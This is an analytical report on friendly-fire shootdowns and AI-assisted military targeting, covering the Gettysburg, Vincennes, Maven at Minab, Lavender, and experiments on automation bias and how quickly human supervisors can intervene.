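The investigators mostly blamed the captain, Hodges. They found that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says that the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times says that he had finished a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not disclosed whom it punished or how.

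The official statements are less clear about how far equipment was to blame. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), cites too little joint training and group cohesion, and a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough, but does not mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes faults in the IFF and the radar plane. But the investigation, in passages quoted by TWZ, lists the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that led to the shot.

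The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the Gettysburg incident. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. The fleet had sent more than 30 surface warships into the fighting, but only one is publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet. The fault was probably dangerous only in combination with other conditions, such as the new watch and the belief that the jets had landed.

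So Aegis did not work as designed aboard the Gettysburg. The crew could still have held fire, because an aircraft that sends no IFF reply is unidentified, not necessarily hostile. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This looks like automation bias, though the crew also concluded for themselves that two unknown aircraft were missiles.

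### Why approval can fail twice

Automating the decision to fire might not have saved Flight 655. The Vincennes is sometimes used as an argument for trusting the machine, because Aegis measured the altitude correctly and people misread it. But somebody would still have had to write the rule for when to fire, and a rule to shoot any aircraft that came from Iran, flew toward the ship and ignored warnings would have destroyed the plane even with the correct altitude. Rogers waited about 80 seconds beyond the 20-mile point at which he had said he would fire, which such a rule might not have done. The delay did not help, because nobody used it to read the altitude off a console.

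The captain's approval on the Gettysburg depended on the same faulty picture that had produced the targets. An independent check would have needed other information, such as a count of the aircraft that had landed. As with the British Tornado in 2003, the missing IFF reply removed the most direct evidence that the target was friendly, and the approving officer did not find any other in time.

Requiring an operator to approve each target limits a weapon to one wrong attack only if the operator learns of the mistake before the next request. After the Gettysburg's first launch, the missile had to reach the jet, someone had to report the error by radio, and the people listening had to match the report to a screen symbol that still looked like an enemy. Then an officer had to give an order and the crew had to hear it. Approving the second missile's target took less time because the belief that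 had justified the first shot had not changed and the crew had reason to hurry.

The two launches came about a minute apart, and the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a stop. At that pace, a cruiser with enough targets could launch about five missiles in that time. The Gettysburg was tracking three friendly jets, so the number of aircraft limited how many it could have shot down as much as any human decision did.

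The crew of the Vincennes held their false belief much longer. They were still reporting 25 minutes after the shot that they had destroyed an F-14, even though sailors on the Sides had recognised an airliner almost at once. If another airliner had flown toward the ship in that time, Rogers would have had even more reason to expect an attack. An Iranian transport plane did take off from the same airfield while the missiles were flying toward Flight 655. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" too within seconds, but nobody fired at it.

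A commander could require a pause after every launch until someone confirms what the missile hit. That would have protected the second F/A-18, but it would have been dangerous earlier the same night, when real missiles were coming toward the Gettysburg's group.

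## Automated and AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

Official investigators examined the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns, and some of their evidence became public. The wars since 2022 have involved far more software and much less disclosure. Much of this software only finds, describes or ranks possible targets, and people then decide what to attack, so finding the cause of a mistake means examining both the program and the people who relied on it.

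### Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone

A small attack drone usually has a camera and a radio link to its pilot. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, and hills or buildings can block it as the drone descends. Developers on both sides therefore fit some drones with a computer that takes over the final approach. The pilot marks a target on the video image, and the software follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers toward it, even if the radio link is lost.

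Such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive because a person picked the target. Both armies almost certainly use this technology, since manufacturers advertise it and soldiers publish footage of it. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a March 2025 report for CSIS that it raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The hit rate does not measure how many drones struck something their pilots had not chosen.

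The evidence that drones also choose their own targets is weaker. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone, which could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment, had attacked on a small scale without a pilot's approval. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Saker had a product to sell, and the intelligence service was describing an enemy's weapon. The service had examined the V2U's components, so its account of the hardware is fairly reliable, but the presence of a computer powerful enough to select targets is not evidence of how crews use the drone.

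Well-documented errors are scarce, and most fears are inferred from how the software works. A tracker might switch from a tank to the burnt-out vehicle beside it, or keep following a truck after its crew has climbed out to surrender. A program that recognises vehicles might perform worse when snow makes the scene look different from its training images. If the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which leaves little time for circumstances to change, but a drone that searches on its own for half an hour leaves 100 times as long.

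Published footage is a poor guide to how often such accidents happen. Soldiers mostly post successful attacks, and a pilot who loses the link to a drone may also lose the video and never learn what it hit. Each drone can do only a little damage because it carries one warhead, but thousands of drones may share the same flaw in their tracking software.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. Iranian officials put the toll at at least 175.

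Within two weeks, a military investigation reached the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11. The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates people have given it. American forces were attacking a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards on the same block as the school, whose building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images show that the school was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command used the agency's data to create the coordinates.

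The target data were therefore roughly ten years out of date, and several checks could have revealed this. Intelligence officers are supposed to compare old target data with recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers normally look over each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, they can request a pixel-by-pixel software comparison of old and new satellite images. The former officials Albergotti interviewed did not know whether anyone had requested one for Minab. An internet search might also have revealed the error, since the school had its own website.

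One analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to a Bloomberg account retold in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg published the account in September, based on officials who had taken part in the internal inquiry. The Decoder reports that the Los Angeles Times had a similar account of a missed note and unconnected systems.

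Officials cited by Bloomberg also described a shortage of people to check targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered cuts to the offices that work to prevent civilian harm, which left fewer than 20 people doing this work across the department. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Meanwhile, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

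Some of the more damaging claims remain allegations. Three sources told CNN that commanders had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings said that information about targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*, which relays the same CNN report. A general warning about old data would be less damning than one that named this site. In *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch concluded from the first press reports that the United States had not taken all feasible precautions, a legal judgment that no court has tested.

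The Pentagon has not released its findings. In early July an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but more than 120 days after the strike the administration had not directly accepted blame. Members of Congress demanded the report that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By September officials were telling Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. The central finding is still solid, because several news organisations heard matching accounts from officials, and the video and satellite images are consistent with those accounts. The evidence about why each check failed is weaker.

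### What Maven did at Minab

Suspicion fell early on the Maven Smart System, a program by the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, drone video and written intelligence on one screen. Its users can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Albergotti writes that it can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions, and that it does hours or days of work in minutes. It also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to scan and summarise documents.

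Accounts differ on how large a role this software played in choosing the first day's targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 of them. The New York Times writes that Claude helps intelligence officers identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times, and no public answer has settled the question. Albergotti's sources thought the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades, which would mean that people had marked it as a target long before anyone used Maven.

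Officials first attributed the error to ordinary human failure and said new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The later findings include too much reliance on AI among the causes. These statements are compatible. Maven did not write the false entry in the database, but people have less reason to look for such errors when they expect a program to catch them. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not.

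Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. If that describes the system the Pentagon ordered, Maven worked as designed and its users made the false assumption. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies people have missed. This suggests the earlier version could not do this, though the company has not published its specification.

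Correct processing of outdated data explains well how a school came to be on a target list, but it explains less well why the school stayed there. Old entries are unavoidable in a large database, which is why armed forces check them before a strike. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 entries are dangerously out of date. If reviewers catch nine of them, one wrong attack remains. If reviewers are rushed and catch only half, five remain, even though the software is just as accurate. Extra reviewers add little if they all consult the same entry, much as the second Patriot battery's matching report added little in 2003.

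The same kind of mistake happened before Maven existed. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the American airstrike killed three people. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the error at Minab, because software can compare images and search public records faster than people can. That is plausible if somebody has told the program to look for schools, but the argument compares the people who failed at Minab with a check that nobody is known to have run. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that users could come to rely too much on the machine's output and cut short their own review. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may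 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions.

### Early Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven began as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to train software to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. It reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, author of a 2026 book on the programme. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) makes a rough comparison of strikes in Somalia before and after that date, using records from Airwars, which has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007.

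The method was to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which it is easy to work out the deaths per strike:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
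| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, while strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians (153 × 25 ÷ 64). So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes as well, since its purpose was to speed up targeting, but a government can also order more strikes for other reasons.

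The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), which could easily be chance. If the true risk had not changed and the strikes were independent, a gap at least that large would appear more than one time in four.

The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The relaxed rules therefore also covered about the last eight months of the earlier period, which makes it even harder to separate their effect from Maven's.

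Shabibi also does not know which strikes used the software, because that remains classified. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version that Airwars published, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support this limited claim and count against the confident promise that such software makes strikes more precise, but they cannot show that Maven made strikes less precise.

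In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and wounded a third, Barakat, who lost an arm. Barakat said the two men were farm labourers driving him home. If Maven only detected the presence of a vehicle, its output was correct, and the mistake was in deciding that the vehicle was hostile. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

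US Africa Command, which runs the campaign in Somalia, has long disputed outside counts of civilian casualties. In February 2020 it acknowledged only two from more than a decade of strikes and raids, according to The Intercept (2020), although its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 that alleged at least 18. The command said that an earlier Amnesty International investigation did not accurately reflect its record but that it could not share the reasons, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. These statements predate Shabibi's analysis and concern the number of casualties rather than Maven.

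### Lavender and an accepted error rate

The people who used the software at Minab and Barisha apparently did not expect the error, but Israeli officers have described a system whose users knew roughly how often it was wrong and used it anyway. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. The article relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

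By their account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and then scored people in Gaza on how closely they matched. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target, so a lower threshold produced more names and more mistakes. At its peak, the list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people. The army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent to be correct. Some officers said they then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

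A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. The error rate may also have varied with the threshold, and it may have been higher than the sample suggested. One officer said the training data had included civil defence workers under a loose definition of a Hamas operative. If the people who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted such workers as correctly marked. The officers said Lavender also wrongly marked police, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

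The officers also said that the army had at times permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Planners would have expected those deaths even if Lavender had identified the right man, so they would not be identification errors. But permitting them would make an identification error more harmful, because an attack on a wrongly identified man at home could also kill his family and neighbours.

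The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and apply international law and the army's own restrictions, and that it did not carry out strikes whose expected harm to civilians was excessive.

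The officers said they had worked with Lavender, and their accounts agree on many details, so the system probably existed and affected targeting. Its error rate and the 20-second checks are less certain because no outsider has examined the program or its records. If the officers are right, Lavender worked as designed even when it named the wrong person, because the people using it had decided to accept that one name in ten could be wrong.

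### Pilots who shot at their own side

The war with Iran also produced two incidents in which people are the main suspected cause. In the first, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on March 2, 2026. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed Kuwaiti air defences and noted that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time.

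At first a missile battery seemed to be responsible, as in 2003. A day later, people familiar with the incident said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. The pilot found the incident perplexing. A fighter crew should first query the other aircraft's IFF and, if no friendly code comes back, fly close enough to identify it by eye. Even an aircraft with its IFF switched off would not be a lawful target merely for flying past. However, Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

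In a second, more recent case, an American F-16 crashed near Iran on December 4, and its pilot ejected. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reported that two days later the military blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, but that the Pentagon would not call it friendly fire. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* used the term and attributed the finding to Central Command. The finding is preliminary, and the military has not explained what went wrong with the targeting.

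If the reports are right, a pilot attacked a friendly aircraft, as the crew of the Gettysburg had done from a ship in 2024. Neither failure was purely human, because pilots, like ship crews, depend on radar, IFF and displays. But a fair argument against automated weapons has to include these failures too.

The Kuwaiti case also suggests that people, like machines, can repeat an error. If one pilot shot down all three jets, that pilot made the same mistake three times in quick succession. But the pilot would soon have run out of ammunition, and other Kuwaiti pilots would not necessarily have shared the mistaken belief.

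### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

To compare these systems with people, researchers would need to know how often each attacks the wrong target:

*accident rate = wrong attacks ÷ all comparable uses*

Neither the total number of wrong attacks nor the total number of uses is available. Suppose outsiders confirm ten wrong attacks by a certain kind of drone. If armies have used it 1,000 times, the confirmed rate is 1 percent, and if they have used it 100,000 times, the rate is 0.01 percent. Since outsiders may have learned of every wrong attack or of only one in five, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01 to 5 percent, a 500-fold range.

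Dividing one school by the 1,000 targets of the war's first day would not give a reliable error rate, because nobody outside the military has checked the other targets and the Pentagon has not disclosed what Maven did for each. In Somalia, Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. It still announced at least 104 strikes in 2026 by December 1, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

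Official casualty counts sometimes appear late. In August 2026 a Defense Department report to Congress accepted that two American attacks in Yemen the previous year had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Even a complete list of casualties would not show whether software helped choose the targets or what share of the errors it caused.

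Armed forces have some good reasons for secrecy. An enemy who knew the conditions in which a drone loses its target would try to create them. Secrecy also hides mistakes, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose it serves in a given case.

The human error rate is no easier to find. Central Command's chief said on March 3 that 200 fighters had taken part in the campaign against Iran and carried out 2,000 strikes. But the risk of shooting down a friendly jet depends on how often armed crews meet one, and nobody has published that figure. It is also unclear whether the Kuwait incident counts as one error or three. Pilots and machines also rarely do the same job. An army that uses self-guiding drones mainly where jamming is worst gives them the hardest attacks, which would make the software look worse than a pilot who flies in clear conditions.

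Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have had some terrible accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers because companies report crashes and miles driven. The Senate's proposed record of failures and near misses would provide data similar to crash reports for American autonomous weapons, but researchers would also need a count of all uses to calculate a failure rate. The record might not cover a program such as Maven, which helps people choose targets but does not fire at them.

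## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Armies do not publish every error and every use of their systems, but researchers can count both in an experiment. The results are relevant to the main safeguard on a supervised autonomous weapon, which is the person who watches it and can stop it. That person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to decide to stop the weapon, and do so before it fires again.

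### How long it takes to step in

Most of the timing evidence comes from drivers taking back control of a self-driving car, usually in a simulator. Researchers measure the time from when an alarm sounds or a hazard appears to when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was no hurry.

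Understanding the traffic takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked how fast each was moving relative to their own. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

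| What the person does | Time after the alarm, or time spent watching | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up from another task | 0.5 seconds | Earlier work cited by Lu and colleagues |
| Puts hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds | Earlier work cited by Lu and colleagues |
| Brakes or steers | 2.25 to 3.95 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| Knows where the other cars are | 7 to 12 seconds | Lu and colleagues |
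| Knows how fast they are moving | 20 seconds or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Has the car fully under control | Up to 20 to 40 seconds | Earlier work cited by Lu and colleagues |

The rows come from different experiments, so their times should not be added together. They suggest that drivers usually act before they understand the scene. That often works on a road, where braking is a sensible response to most hazards. Holding fire is just as simple, but it can be fatal if the target is a real missile. A supervisor who must identify the target before stopping the weapon needs the longer times in the table.

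The drone in the earlier worked example attacked every 15 seconds. A supervisor who needed three seconds to stop it would do so before its second attack, but one who needed 20 would not.

Averages also hide slow responders. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 results from the literature, but the individual results, which are mostly group averages, range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within a group, a few people typically take much longer than the rest, so a system that allows only the average time will not give them enough time to take over.

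Command crews would probably take longer to respond than the people in these experiments. Drivers hear an alarm or see an obstacle, but a weapon that follows a bad specification raises no alarm, because the target meets its criteria, so the supervisor has to notice the error some other way. Command crews also pass information by voice and wait for orders. On the Gettysburg, the order to stop took almost five minutes, more than seven times the longest figure in the table.

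Ships' control rooms are a closer comparison. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* cites studies that suggest a safe takeover takes about 20 seconds or more, even for someone already in the room. This estimate assumes the person eventually reads the situation correctly, which the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did not.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias causes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice.

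In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested student volunteers on a simulated flight task. Some of the students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They monitored the instruments less well than students who had no aid. They missed events the computer did not announce, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

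Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a more military task for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

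People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Half the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants had got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, so many were close to guessing, and following the advice did little harm to their accuracy.

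In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) distinguished good advice from bad. In May 2025, they ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analyzed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

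When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3) for the civilians. The intervals do not overlap. The estimates account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes toward AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets still followed bad advice about one time in twelve on a task they could check for themselves.

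Real crews might do worse, because everyone in these experiments had to answer before seeing the advice. A Patriot operator sees the computer's label from the start and may never form a separate opinion.

Other evidence suggests that laboratory experiments overestimate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The four studies that found no bias all used experts doing work that suited their jobs, and bias was much weaker in the positive studies that did the same. Expertise does not fully protect against bias, though, since the Patriot crews of 2003 were also doing their own jobs.

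### Distrusting a correct machine

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The largest recent military study found algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers rebuilt a program that a military uses to help choose targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program. The gap was widest when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage.

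The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers always automatically approve whatever a computer proposes. But it compares trust in two sources, not the ability to spot a wrong target. An officer could approve fewer of the program's strikes and still miss most of its errors. A survey also cannot recreate the pressure of working through thousands of names in a war, as the officers who described Lavender said they had done. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about drawing conclusions from a single study.

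The West Point experiment seems to show even stronger aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is doubtful because only about half the trials offered correct advice, so cadets would have rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations.

A likelier explanation is that the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper says it kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice before any exclusions, which is close to the 516 the paper counts. The paper also acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's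 own answer.

The paper cites the Vincennes as a real case of aversion, claiming that Aegis had correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The Navy's investigation does not support that account. Aegis left identification to the crew, and the officers who believed the aircraft was descending had not looked at the computer's figure.

Distrust can also save lives, as it did in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false. Supervisors need to work out whether a machine is right in each case, and they cannot do that by trusting or distrusting computers in general.

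### Why attention fades

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they missed noticeably more of them. Supervising a reliable machine is a similar task. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

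One reason supervisors stop checking automated systems is that checks rarely find an error. If a system is wrong once in 10,000 cases and each check takes 30 seconds, a supervisor would spend about 83 hours checking for every error found. All the other checks would confirm that the system was right, so the supervisor would learn to stop looking.

A more accurate system can therefore improve safety less than its error rate suggests. In a million cases, the system above makes 100 errors. If its supervisors catch 90 percent, ten get through. A system that errs a tenth as often makes ten errors, but if its supervisors have grown complacent and catch only 10 percent, nine get through. These catch rates are invented, and attention may not fall this far, but they show how complacency could cancel almost all the benefit of a more accurate system.

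Knowing about the problem does not always prevent it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, quotes an email that Tesla's president wrote after testing Autopilot, before the first fatal American crash involving the system in 2016. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The study also notes that automation gives pilots fewer chances to practise difficult flying, so their skills may be weakest when they have to take over.

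Experiments on weapon supervisors rarely last long enough to show much of this. The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, and the reward was 0.1 percent of the points in a course. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* describes an experiment closer to the work of a command post, in which 32 people supervised simulated ships for either 5 or 30 minutes before they had to step in. A Patriot crew, by contrast, may wait for weeks, and its mistakes can kill people.

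These differences could make the results either too pessimistic or too optimistic. Higher stakes should make crews more careful, but fatigue and fear should make them less careful. The aircraft tests also measured only errors of commission, so they don't show how often cadets would miss a threat that the machine failed to report.

### Patriot and Aegis crews

Records of real crews cover a longer period than the experiments, though nobody controlled the conditions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compared how the US Army used Patriot and the US Navy used Aegis, two similar air-defence systems. Both have a mode in which the system fires by itself unless a person stops it, but the two services developed very different routines for using them.

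Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default. This guidance, rote training and the system's success in 1991 encouraged crews to trust the computer. In 2003, they largely relied on its label when deciding whether to fire, even in semi-automatic mode.

The Navy gave people more of the work. Several trained sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that their IFF equipment might not be working. Yet it also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

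Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that neither approach removes the risk. A month after they published, the Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets while its IFF was faulty. The comparison shows that similar machines can leave very different amounts of judgment to their operators. Which service's approach is safer can't be determined from it, because it covers only a few accidents, the two systems had different missions, and nobody has counted how often each crew faced a comparable decision.

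Organisations can also build errors into their rules. Kahn and colleagues point out that if commanders order staff to trust a program more than its accuracy justifies, even unbiased staff can make mistakes. They apply this to Lavender, arguing that its use reflected the level of certainty that Israeli commanders had accepted, and that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. The officers who described 20-second checks contradict this, but on either account better-trained operators would not have solved the whole problem.

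### Remedies

The most direct military evidence is about explanations, and it concerns distrust of the program. According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information led participants in the Israeli experiments to trust the program as much as they trusted human analysts. Explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the program's advice, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Greater trust helps if the program is right, but if it is wrong, an explanation helps only if it gives the officer something to check, such as the date of a satellite image. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

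Displays of confidence carry a similar risk. In the West Point experiment, some recommendations came with a statement that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time after such advice and 4.6 percent of the time when the adviser was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this difference as well-judged trust. It was reasonable for the cadets to give weight to the claim of testing, but advice from the tested adviser was no more likely to be right. A weapon's operators would face the same risk with a program as overconfident as the Air Force's experimental target finder.

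Most of the evidence for forced pauses is indirect. Liang and colleagues found that drivers do better with somewhat more time than they need, but worse with far too much. Extra time does not help if nobody uses it to look for new information, as happened when Captain Rogers held fire on the Vincennes. A pause that required an operator to read him the altitude from a console would have addressed that error directly. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues supports this kind of design. It found that the most effective measures make people think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently.

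Louder or more frequent alerts can help people react faster to a known hazard. In the driving studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to an audible alarm than to a purely visual one, although only a few studies made that comparison. Alerts are less reliable at keeping people attentive for hours. The driver in the 2016 Tesla crash had ignored several alerts. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent warnings and checks, and four months later American regulators began investigating the recalled system and the update.

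Failure drills also make people faster. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 1.00 second sooner on their second takeover than on their first. Some of that gain may come from expecting another alarm, since drivers who could anticipate one were about half a second faster. But several of the studies found that drivers who reacted quickly under pressure braked or steered dangerously hard.

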